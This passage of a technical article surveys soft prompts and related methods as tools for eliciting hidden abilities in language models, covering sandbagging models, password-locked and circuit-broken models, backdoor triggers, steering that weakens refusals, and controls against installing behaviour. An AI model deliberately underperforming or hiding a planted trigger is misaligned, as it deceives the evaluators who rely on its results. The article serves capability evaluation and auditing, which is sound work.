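One of the two text methods supplied the first words of the answer, and the other added five worked examples to the prompt. Other methods added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models, either with LoRA or in full.

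Their own method concerns attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They measured how closely the heads' outputs varied together when the model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging. They then picked the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. For each one, they replaced the output z with

z′ = g·z + u(vᵀz)

where the number g and the vectors u and v are trainable. Both g and u start at zero, so training begins with the head switched off. The original weights stay frozen.

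On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | 47 | 17 |
| First words of the answer | 31 | 68 | 42 | 28 |
| Five worked examples | 16 | 73 | 51 | 20 |
| Noise in the weights | 33 | 56 | 46 | 41 |
| LoRA | 65 | 57 | 60 | 74 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68 | 64 | 62 | – |
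| Trained attention heads | 71 | 70 | 64 | 77 |

Text prompts were unpredictable. Including five worked examples in the prompt outperformed fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B but made Mistral-24B even less accurate. Fine-tuning was more effective on the other three models, though its results varied widely between runs. On Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation for full fine-tuning was about 19 percentage points.

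Supplying the first words raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 40 points without any optimised vectors. This gives some reason to think that the agreeable openings contributed to Schwinn and colleagues' scores on the Harry Potter test, although the models and tasks are different.

This comparison did not include soft prompts. The most similar method was the trained attention heads, which also leave the original weights frozen and adjust relatively few parameters. Their success shows that a small learned change can overcome an instruction to underperform. But that change takes place inside the network, and soft prompts, which only add vectors at the input, might not be able to reproduce it.

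Niyigaba and colleagues also tested Mistral models whose training had taught them to hide an ability. The models came from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues. Some were password-locked. Others had undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | First words | Five examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Trained heads |
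|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57 | 58 | 39 | 28 | 52 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 50 | 51 | 21 | 18 | 52 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61 | 27 | 55 | 58 | 57 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 25 | 28 | 34 | 29 | 39 |

Text prompts unlocked the password-locked models better than fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning had worked very well for Greenblatt and colleagues. This is encouraging for soft prompts. The embeddings of five worked examples are a possible soft prompt, so there are soft prompts that reach 58% on the first model. An evaluator could start the search from those embeddings. The circuit-broken instruct model would be a harder test, since neither text method got above 28%.

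Erkan and colleagues' two measures could help interpret such a test. A password-locked model typically gives wrong answers in an acceptable format, so learning the format should hardly change its score. If a soft prompt raised the locked model's knowledge accuracy on new questions, but the same search did not change an honest reference model's knowledge accuracy, better formatting could not explain the difference.

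## Does a successful soft prompt show that the behaviour was already in the model?

A successful soft prompt does not by itself show that a behaviour was already in the model, because the vectors may contain the target output. A soft prompt of sixteen vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while the target may be a sentence of ten words. An evaluator wants to elicit a behaviour the model already has, but the search may instead install one by storing in the vectors whatever the model lacks. Evaluators can often tell which happened by running controls, but few published experiments include them.

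### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single vector can make a frozen model reproduce. They put one trainable vector in front of a passage and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict that passage. Each passage had its own vector. The passages came from old books, from fan fiction published too recently to be in the models' training data, and from random lists of words. The table gives the longest passages, in tokens, that the models predicted with 99% accuracy:

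| Model | Books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

No model could have known the random lists beforehand, so the vector must have supplied them. Kuratov and colleagues measured its contribution as

information gain = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

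where H is the number of bits the model needs to encode the text, or the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,900 bits on books and 4,500 on random words. The model can guess part of a book by itself, so a similar number of bits covers more tokens. If each token of a ten-token answer costs the model 5 bits, the whole answer takes 50 bits, or about 1% of what one vector can supply. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens.

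These accuracies come from tests in which the model saw the correct earlier tokens at every step, which is easier than continuing from its own output. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors with 99.96% accuracy on the easier test averaged 40% when Llama-3.1-8B continued from its own output. They then lengthened the target one token at a time, adding a token only after the model had reproduced all the previous ones correctly. With this method, a single vector made the model write an average of 1,438 target tokens without error.

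Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed the earlier tokens. Their input was one trained vector followed by many copies of another, and the model had to produce the whole text in a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B still produced 512 tokens of random words with at least 99% accuracy.

Tarasov and colleagues removed all but the first of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and briefly fine-tuned what was left. A single vector could still make the model reproduce 97 tokens exactly. An evaluator who gets a model to output one fixed string therefore learns very little about the model, because the same search would probably have worked for almost any string of that length.

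### What soft prompts can and cannot install

Soft prompts can also produce behaviour more general than reciting a text. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained six-vector soft prompts to make a small Transformer with random weights predict flips of a coin whose bias was unknown. With the soft prompt, the untrained network came close to the best possible predictor on sequences of up to 50 flips, the length used to train the prompt. Its predictions quickly got worse on longer sequences.

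They also found a behaviour that soft prompts could not install. They pretrained a network on flips of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt it to new tasks. Six vectors were enough to make its predictions optimal for a coin that landed heads 20% of the time, but not for a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. For the second coin, 25 vectors were still not enough, but fine-tuning the weights worked.

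Genewein and colleagues explain this by treating the trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of possible biases and narrows it as evidence arrives. A prompt acts as extra evidence, so it can concentrate the network's estimate around one bias but cannot split it between two separate ones. The theory strictly covers only prompts of real tokens, but the soft prompts in the experiment also failed to split the estimate.

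A successful soft prompt can still be evidence that the behaviour was already in the model, because there are some behaviours a soft prompt cannot supply. But it has ample room for a short answer and some room for a general rule, so the evaluator has to find out whether the prompt could have supplied the behaviour in question.

### Running the same search on a reference model

The most direct control is to run the same search on a reference model, which is comparable to the suspect model but lacks the hidden behaviour. If the search succeeds equally well on both, its success on the suspect model can be explained without a hidden behaviour.

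Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this with TOFU, the benchmark of facts about made-up authors. They compared base models that had never seen the facts, models fine-tuned on them, and fine-tuned models that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they optimised a soft prompt to produce the complete answer, doubling the number of vectors whenever the search failed.

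The Llama 2 base model needed 3.1 vectors on average, the fine-tuned model 3.0 and the unlearned models 3.1 to 3.4. The results for Llama 3 were similar. None of the differences was statistically significant. Since the base models could not have known anything about the made-up authors, the soft prompts must have supplied the answers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are too powerful for auditing unlearning. This is right for their design, which put the whole answer in the target and used a separate soft prompt for each question, but it does not follow for Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter test, where the target contained only an affirmative opening. However, the Harry Potter test had no reference model that had never learned the facts, so it can't show how many answers such a model would have guessed correctly.

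A clean multilingual model can also write German, so a soft prompt that produces German does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor that switches its language. The evaluator has to compare how hard it is to find such a prompt for the suspect model and for a reference model. The best reference is the same model before the training that might have planted the behaviour, because a smaller or less capable model may differ from the suspect model for many reasons other than a backdoor.

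### Keeping the answer out of the search

Testing the soft prompt on inputs that the search never used rules out the possibility that its vectors have memorised the answers. But the vectors could store a general rule, such as the equivalent of "answer in German", so the evaluator still needs a reference model.

To test whether a fact was already in the model, a particularly good control is to train the soft prompt on a target that leaves out the answer, such as the opening "Sure, the answer is". The soft prompt can't learn the answer from that target, however many numbers its vectors contain. This control is harder to apply to behaviours such as switching to German, because the target output is itself an example of the behaviour.

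Choosing among soft prompts can still leak the answer. An evaluator who tries 100 versions and keeps the one that gives the right answer can add as much as log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information, which is enough to pick one name from a list of about 100. This is another reason to score the chosen version on separate questions.

Using many varied examples also makes it harder for a soft prompt to memorise the answers. Suppose the search uses 1,000 questions whose answers take 50 bits each to encode. Storing them all would take 50,000 bits, about ten times what one vector supplied in Llama-3.1-8B. If one vector worked on all 1,000, most of the answers would have to come from the model.

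One of Nordby's experiments fits this reasoning. He trained soft prompts on about 15 million tokens from the Pile, the Pythia models' original training data, to see if the models would then predict it better. Even 64 vectors gave no improvement on any of the three models. If capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors, Kuratov and colleagues' measurements suggest that 64 vectors might hold about 28,000 bits for the 410-million-parameter model, or only 0.002 bits for each of the 15 million tokens. Training a soft prompt therefore does not always lower the loss, and on a broad enough task the information it can store hardly matters.

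### Random targets and limits on the vectors

Optimising a soft prompt towards random targets shows how much the search can force out of a model with no help from what the model knows. Chen and colleagues used strings drawn at random from the 94 printable keyboard characters. The model could produce 150 of these characters with one vector and over 400 with ten. They restarted failed runs up to ten times and did not look for the longest possible string.

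A fair comparison uses a random string with the same number of bits of information as the real target, not the same length, because a sentence to which the model assigns a high probability takes fewer bits to specify than a random string of equal length. If both need about the same number of vectors and updates, the vectors may simply be storing the target. If the real target needs far fewer, the model is probably contributing something. For a set of questions, the equivalent control shuffles the answers so that each question has the wrong one. If the search fits the shuffled set as easily as the correct one, it is memorising the answers.

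An evaluator can also restrict the soft prompt. Using fewer vectors reduces how much it can store, but even a single vector can store a short answer. Limiting the vectors' norm, or magnitude, keeps them from reaching extreme values that no real token has. None of the capacity experiments above tested a norm limit, so it is unclear how much it would reduce storage.

Changing only some of the numbers in a soft prompt gives a clearer bound on how much information the search can add. If it changes 112 numbers of 16 bits each, their values can store at most 1,792 bits, and the choice of which numbers to change can store some more. That is far less than a full vector holds but still much more than the 50 bits of the ten-token answer, so limits like this are most useful together with many varied examples.

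### Behaviour that the loss did not reward

Training adjusts the soft prompt's vectors only to lower the loss, so behaviour that the loss didn't reward is useful evidence that the prompt has found something already in the model. Suppose the suspected backdoor makes a model switch to German and sign each answer with an odd name. If a soft prompt trained only to produce German also produces the signature, it has probably triggered the backdoor, because an ordinary instruction to write German would not explain the name.

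Nordby saw something similar in TinyLlama. The soft prompt that he optimised to predict web text also made the chat version far more likely to comply with questionable requests while still acting as the assistant, although the loss did not target this behaviour. However, the evidence is a few sample conversations, and a soft prompt might have the same effect by broadly disrupting the chat training.

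A trained vector can severely disrupt a model's performance. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 41% when they added a vector trained to reproduce the passage, even though the passage was still in the input. On MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero and the output contained no usable answers. A random vector did little harm.

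They then stopped the model from attending to the trained vector in its early layers. HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the passage. The vector seems to make the model produce the passage by overriding computation that the model needs for other purposes. Checking a successful soft prompt for this kind of damage would make sense, because a model that shows the target behaviour but can no longer answer simple questions is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than one that otherwise works normally. Nobody seems to have tested whether the amount of damage reliably shows if a soft prompt elicited a behaviour or installed it.

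### Nordby's conditional distance

Nordby tries to turn the objection into a measurement with conditional distance, the number of vectors needed to elicit a behaviour. If a soft prompt supplies information, this number indicates how much the model needs before it shows the behaviour. If no number of vectors is enough, inputs alone may not be able to produce the behaviour.

For a model M, a set of examples D and a loss threshold T, the distance is

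C(M, D, T) = the smallest n such that L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where L(M, D, n) is the loss with the best soft prompt of n vectors. Many tasks have no obvious threshold. For these, Nordby uses the distance to saturation, the point where another vector no longer helps much:

S(M, D) = the smallest n such that L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the smallest improvement worth counting. Nordby's paper puts the two losses in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because any fall in the loss would then satisfy the condition.

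The losses for Pythia-160M show how the measure works:

| Vectors | Repeat 1 token | Repeat 5 tokens | Repeat 9 tokens | Pathfinding | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 16.3 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 3.39 | 4.04 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.673 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.579 | 0.370 | 0.593 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.611 | 1.01 |
| 256 | – | – | – | – | 0.944 |
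| 1,024 | – | – | – | – | 0.910 |

With T = 1, and counting only the lengths Nordby tried, the distance is one vector for repeating a single token, 16 for either longer string, four for pathfinding and 256 for chess. On the smaller 70-million-parameter model, the loss for chess stopped improving at about 512 vectors, where it was 0.994, compared with 0.995 at 1,024.

Larger models generally needed fewer vectors. With one vector, the loss for repeating a single token was 1.81 on the 70-million-parameter model and 0.158 on the 410-million-parameter one. On pathfinding, 16 vectors gave a loss of 0.678 on the smallest model and 0.544 on the largest. Nordby interprets these results as a sign that behaviours become easier to reach as models grow. But a vector can also make a larger model produce a larger amount of random text, so some of the improvement may come from capacity.

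### What the distance depends on

Pathfinding looks closer than repeating a five-token string partly because the two losses have different scales. Each pathfinding step is one of six symbols, so a random guess has a loss of 1.79. In the repetition task, a random guess among all the tokens in Pythia's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. Reaching the threshold of 1 therefore requires a much larger improvement over random guessing in the repetition task, which makes distances for different tasks hard to compare.

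The distance also reflects a mix of what was already in the model and what the vectors supply. The nine-token string was "the great and terrible meowster jones". Pythia models can already repeat patterns, so the search elicited the repetition. But nothing in the preceding text prompted them to write this phrase, so the vectors had to supply it.

For chess, the number of vectors is a misleading measure of how much the search could store, because neural networks computed the vectors from the players' ratings. With 1,024 vectors on Pythia-160M, these networks have about 102 million trainable numbers, compared with 160 million in the language model. The researcher tested on games from the following month, so the networks had not memorised the test games, but they had ample capacity to store common openings and the format of the moves. He suspects that the models had no significant hidden chess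 ability and that the soft prompts combined unrelated mechanisms in them.

The loss can level off as vectors are added without the behaviour appearing. In another task, Nordby trained soft prompts to make a model predict the token eight places ahead. On the 410-million-parameter model, the loss fell from 12.3 to 7.48 with one vector and to 7.10 with 64. The curve had nearly flattened, but the samples showed no clear sign of skipping ahead. Nordby suggests that the soft prompt may simply have pushed the model towards common words.

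The definition assumes that the search finds the best soft prompt of each length, but real searches often don't. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 3,000 updates to 10,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The models had not changed, so a measured distance is only an upper bound that a better search may lower.

Loss that rises with the number of vectors is a sign that the search has fallen short. This happened in the pathfinding results and also when Nordby trained Pythia-160M to predict one token further ahead than usual, where the loss was 7.56 with 16 vectors and 8.31 with 64. Also oddly, in the repetition results with 16 vectors, both Pythia-160M and the 410-million-parameter model had a higher loss on the five-token string than on the nine-token one. Nordby attributes this to unstable training and says that most of his tasks did not train to convergence.

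Nordby also tried only a few prompt lengths, so his data cannot show the effect of adding a single vector, which the saturation formula requires. His results separate behaviours that are very easy to elicit from those that are very hard, but small differences in distance mean little. The measure is more useful for comparing two similar models under the same search, because search errors are then more likely to affect both.

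### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is hiding its ability to solve maths problems. The reference is an earlier version of the model, known to be weak at maths. The evaluator trains a universal soft prompt of four vectors on each model, using correct solutions to the same problems, and gives both searches the same number of updates and restarts. The results, which are invented, are:

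| Test | Suspect | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| New maths problems, no soft prompt | 12% | 12% |
| Maths problems used in the search | 88% | 85% |
| New maths problems | 71% | 15% |
| New maths problems, after a search with shuffled solutions | 11% | 12% |
| Physics problems, which the search never used | 58% | 14% |
| Vectors needed to force a random string | 2 | 2 |

The two models perform almost the same on the problems used in the search. These results alone can't rule out that the vectors stored the solutions for the suspect, as they must have done for the reference. On new problems, the suspect gains 59 percentage points and the reference only three. With 200 new problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

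The shuffled search is a control, because any soft prompt might make a model write longer or neater answers. It did not help, so the correct content of the solutions was important. The physics results suggest that the soft prompt brought out a broader ability, although physics problems contain some maths. Both models need two vectors for the random string, so the suspect does not seem easier to control in general. Together, these results support the view that the suspect could already do the maths.

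Other results would support different conclusions. If the reference also reached 71% on new problems, the soft prompt might have taught both models the answer format, or the reference might have had the ability too. If the suspect did well only on the problems used in the search, memorisation would be the likely explanation. If the suspect also needed far fewer vectors than the reference for the random string, its higher score might reflect greater capacity. If the loss was still falling on the reference when the search stopped, the evaluator would have to continue the search before comparing the two models.

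## Would any real text produce the same behaviour?

Often nobody knows whether any real text would produce the same behaviour as a soft prompt. A soft prompt can contain vectors that match no token, and it may put the model into internal states that no text can produce. Some text may still produce the same behaviour, because different internal states can lead to the same output. Researchers have tried several ways of turning soft prompts back into words. These sometimes recover the gist of a task, but none is reliable enough to show, when it fails, that no suitable text exists.

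### Scattered points in a continuous space

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each position in a text prompt has 150,000 possible vectors. If a vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, each position in a soft prompt has about 2^65,536 possible vectors, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

The set of all texts is countable, meaning that one could in principle list them one after another, even with no limit on their length. No such list can contain every point of a continuous space, so some points match no text. A vector drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of matching a text exactly.

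Even if a soft prompt's vectors don't match those of any real text, some text could still have the same effect, which is all the evaluator needs. "What is two plus two?" and "Add 2 and 2" share hardly any tokens, but both get the answer 4. There would be stronger evidence against an equivalent text if the soft prompt put the model into an internal state that no text could produce.

### A theorem about steering

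Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a result of this kind for activation steering. A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input. Here the inputs are texts and the outputs are the activations at one layer. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number λ, at every position:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ; Θ) + λv

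F computes the activation at position i from the earlier activations and the current token sᵢ, and Θ stands for the model's weights. According to the theorem, the steered activation r̃ᵢ almost surely differs from every activation that any text produces without steering. "Almost surely" means that exceptions can exist but have probability zero. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the steered activation for one text and the ordinary activation for another. Let g(Θ) be the squared distance between them, which is zero only if they coincide.
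2. F is real-analytic in the weights, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series. So g is real-analytic too.
3. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a negligible set. For example, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random real number is almost surely neither. It is therefore enough to construct one setting of the weights where g is not zero.
4. There are only countably many pairs of texts and positions. Countably many events of probability zero still have probability zero together.

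The proof assumes that the network uses smooth activation functions, such as GELU or tanh, and that it was trained from random weights for a finite number of steps. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random weights to trained ones.

Practitioners usually compute a steering vector as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. For these vectors, the proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say this is always true in practice. But prompts for chat models normally begin and end with the same markers, which seems to violate the assumption. A different proof might not need it.

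The theorem also covers a steering vector chosen to match a particular text's activation at one position, because the match almost surely fails at the next token.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem only rules out an exact match. If a text's activations differed from the steered ones by a millionth, the theorem would still hold, but the model would almost certainly write the same answer. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a text's activations can come. Their theorem also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to a small set of values. In their experiments, though, a Llama model rounded to 4 bits gave similar results.

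### The same behaviour from different internal states

In those experiments, the steered activations were not close to those of any text the researchers tried. The researchers used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position in turn. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token in every case. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

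This search considers only texts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 example exchanges in front of a request. With 32 or more, the Llama model increasingly behaved as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, they asked the model to copy a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its activations again differed from the steered ones.

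A text can therefore produce the same output as steering without producing the same internal state, so an evaluator cannot use the theorem to determine whether a text with the right effect exists. In most of the seven models compared, a one-word text intervention weakened refusals nearly as much as steering did. The exception was a Llama model trained to withstand changes to its activations, on which steering worked in 91% of cases and the text never worked. This is weak evidence that the model resists all texts, because the researchers tried only one.

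### What carries over to soft prompts

Mishra and colleagues state that their claim does not extend to soft prompts. The counting argument still applies, since a trained vector will almost never exactly equal a token's embedding. But steering alters the activations partway through the network, whereas a soft prompt passes through every layer as text does. A proof would have to show that these layers never map a trained soft prompt and a text to the same activations, and even that would rule out only an exact match.

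Unlike text, continuous inputs may be able to produce every internal state of a network. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to prove this block by block. If each part of a network can produce every possible output from some input, so can the whole. This is not true for all weights. For instance, an attention layer whose value matrix is zero can only output zeros.

In a small test, Mishra and colleagues also tried to reproduce a steered answer by optimising soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors, but failed. The failure may reflect their search more than any real barrier, because in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 20 vectors made models answer in German very reliably.

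### Why the nearest words are a poor guide

The simplest way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading the result can be. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, while keeping the vectors close to a text that had nothing to do with the task. The search minimised

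L(P) + γ · ‖P − E‖² / n

where L is the usual loss, P is the soft prompt, E holds the embeddings of the unrelated text and n is the number of vectors. The weight γ, set to 0.01, controls how strongly the search pulls the vectors towards the text. Khashabi and colleagues used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, near unrelated text | Overlap of nearest tokens with that text |
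|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Question types | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

The soft prompts' nearest tokens reproduced the unrelated text almost perfectly, and the prompts lost hardly any accuracy. One soft prompt whose nearest tokens spelled a line of computer code sorted film reviews into five classes as well as an unrestricted one did. Soft prompts kept close to a correct description of the task lost an average of 1.6% of their accuracy, about the same as those kept close to unrelated texts.

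This is possible because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the space, and the vectors in that region can have very different effects. Replacing the trained vector with its nearest token also destroyed most of the effect in the two-number toy model. Khashabi and colleagues found that very short soft prompts were harder to disguise, with an overlap with the chosen text below 60% for prompts of four vectors. Soft prompts were easier to disguise in larger models, as the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% on the largest.

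The experiment shows that an evaluator can't trust a soft prompt's nearest words, but not that those words are always irrelevant, because Khashabi and colleagues chose the texts and started each search from the texts' embeddings. The researchers warn that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority, and present its harmless nearest words as a description of what it does.

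An unrestricted search may end up much further from text. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they caution against comparing the two directly. This is compatible with the earlier result, which shows only that working vectors exist close to text, not that a search will normally find them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reported successful vectors very close to their starting embeddings, so the distance probably depends on the settings of the search. A soft prompt's distance from text, whether large or small, gives little information about what the prompt does.

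Models that handle images show the same pattern. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 vectors to represent 40 visual concepts in three models: an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier. For every model, they found vectors close to unrelated words that worked about as well as vectors close to related ones. For example, a vector whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw a vase.

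Trabucco and colleagues also mapped the vectors from one model's embedding space to another's. Those that had stayed close to their starting words typically stopped working. An ordinary word such as "vase" has much the same meaning in all three models, so the failure suggests that these vectors exploit peculiarities of a single model. The researchers compare the vectors to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model give a wrong output.

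### Optimising with real tokens at every step

Converting a soft prompt to text only at the end gives the search no chance to correct the damage. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, report that the nearest tokens are gibberish and that using them as a prompt loses all the performance the soft prompt had gained. PEZ, which Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, converts the vectors to tokens at every step instead:

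eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · ∇L(Proj(eₜ))

Proj replaces each vector with the nearest token's embedding, so the model only receives real tokens. PEZ computes the gradient at those tokens' embeddings but uses it to update the continuous vector e.

Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with one token at 0 and another at 1. The search starts at the first token, where the gradient is −2, and the step size is 0.1. A method that converted the vector to the nearest token after each step and continued from there would move to 0.2, return to 0 and repeat this forever. PEZ keeps the unconverted vector and updates that instead, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The nearest token is now the one at 1, so the model receives a new input.

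PEZ searches for a new text prompt rather than translating an existing soft prompt. Like GCG, it can follow a misleading gradient. It did badly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, though the models there were trained to resist it.

Patel and colleagues tried PEZ on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, using a small T5 model. The model scored 38% both with no prompt and with PEZ's text, compared with 62% with a soft prompt. The 38% and 62% add up to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "no" without the soft prompt and always "yes" with it. If so, PEZ failed to find a text that produces a very simple behaviour.

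Researchers still use PEZ for images. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes running it for 3,000 steps to find text that matches a given picture, and keeping the best match. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline for image classification.

A text prompt that works may still be unreadable. Patel and colleagues also used RLPrompt, which trains a network by reinforcement learning to write prompts. For classifying film reviews, it produced "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy. When they also rewarded text to which another language model assigned a higher probability, the result was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", with 71% accuracy. Rewarding only the text's probability produced "Site Style Set Style :", with accuracy no better than chance. The first string would be enough to show an evaluator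 that a text can produce the behaviour, even though it doesn't explain the behaviour.

### Asking the model to describe the soft prompt

Since the model can act on a soft prompt, it may also be able to describe it. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced InSPEcT, a method that copies the activations caused by a soft prompt into a second prompt that asks for a description. The descriptions were often accurate, and more so when the soft prompt performed its task well. A longer version of the method revealed biased features in some soft prompts, and these features were associated with biased predictions.

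InSPEcT needs a good choice of two layers, one to copy from and one to copy into. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) had to try 1,024 combinations on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and most gave nonsense. They therefore trained a second copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text, using soft prompts for 539 tasks paired with written instructions for those tasks.

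They then tested the translations as prompts on 96 new tasks. For each task, they generated ten translations and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. They scored each of the model's answers by how many words it shared, in order, with the correct answer. The soft prompts scored 0.7 on average and the translations scored 0.22, about 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%.

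The 32% understates how well the translator works, because even the original written instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. Most of the soft prompt's performance therefore seems to come from something a correct task description leaves out, such as the exact form of the answers. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator learned to describe what a task is, but not how the soft prompt gets the model to solve it.

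The translations can also be fluent but wrong. One soft prompt rated film reviews on a five-point scale from terrible to great, but the translator described it as sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet and general information. Running the description as a prompt would expose such an error. The translator also works only with soft prompts for the model it was trained on. Its training tasks were ordinary, so it might describe a hidden behaviour badly.

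### Training the soft prompt inside a sentence

The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) suggests making soft prompts easier to describe from the start. Its experiments used soft prompts of four vectors on Gemma 3 4B. The first experiment searched for a soft prompt that would give the model the same output probabilities as the instruction "Be concise." The soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between having the instruction and not having it. Its nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean. When asked what the soft prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite."

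The second search placed the same number of vectors inside short sentences, such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "Please ___", and varied the sentence during training. This soft prompt closed 99% of the gap, and the model described it as "Be concise." Placing the vectors inside a sentence also helped with a soft prompt for Spanish. The model answered "Please respond in Spanish", whereas with the vectors in front of the message it had written its descriptions in Spanish and never clearly identified the instruction.

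The post also compares the model's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of these, and the one trained inside sentences activated 36, which is still under 7%. So even a soft prompt that the model describes perfectly can leave it in quite a different internal state from the one the written instruction produces.

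A suitable text was known to exist in both of these cases. The third target was a dark, literary voice produced by a steering vector, and nobody had an instruction for it. The soft prompt trained inside sentences closed only 66% of the gap on this target, compared with 76% for the ordinary soft prompt. The model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits the style, but also the names of characters who don't exist. A companion post, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, says that no single description captures the full behaviour.

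A good description of the soft prompt would still not reveal a planted trigger. If the soft prompt makes a backdoored model write German, the model will probably describe it as "Speak in German." Searching directly over real tokens, as Li and colleagues did on classifiers, has been more successful at recovering triggers.

### When no text is found

If every attempt to get from the soft prompt back to text fails, an evaluator can claim that certain vectors produce the behaviour and that specified searches found no text that does. The evaluator can't claim that no such text exists, because searches can miss text that exists. In *ToxScreen*, every model had a planted trigger, and GCG recovered none of them.

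The evaluator can estimate how much a failed search should count by running the same search on models with known triggers. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that some text produces the behaviour, and the search succeeds on 40% of the test models. After a failure, the chance that such a text exists falls only to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%. If the planted triggers were easier to find than a real one would be, the chance should fall even less.

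Whether it matters that no real text produces the behaviour depends on who can feed vectors directly into the model. If a developer has released the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can use the soft prompt to produce the behaviour without such a text. But they could also fine-tune the model, so the soft prompt may add little to what they can already do.

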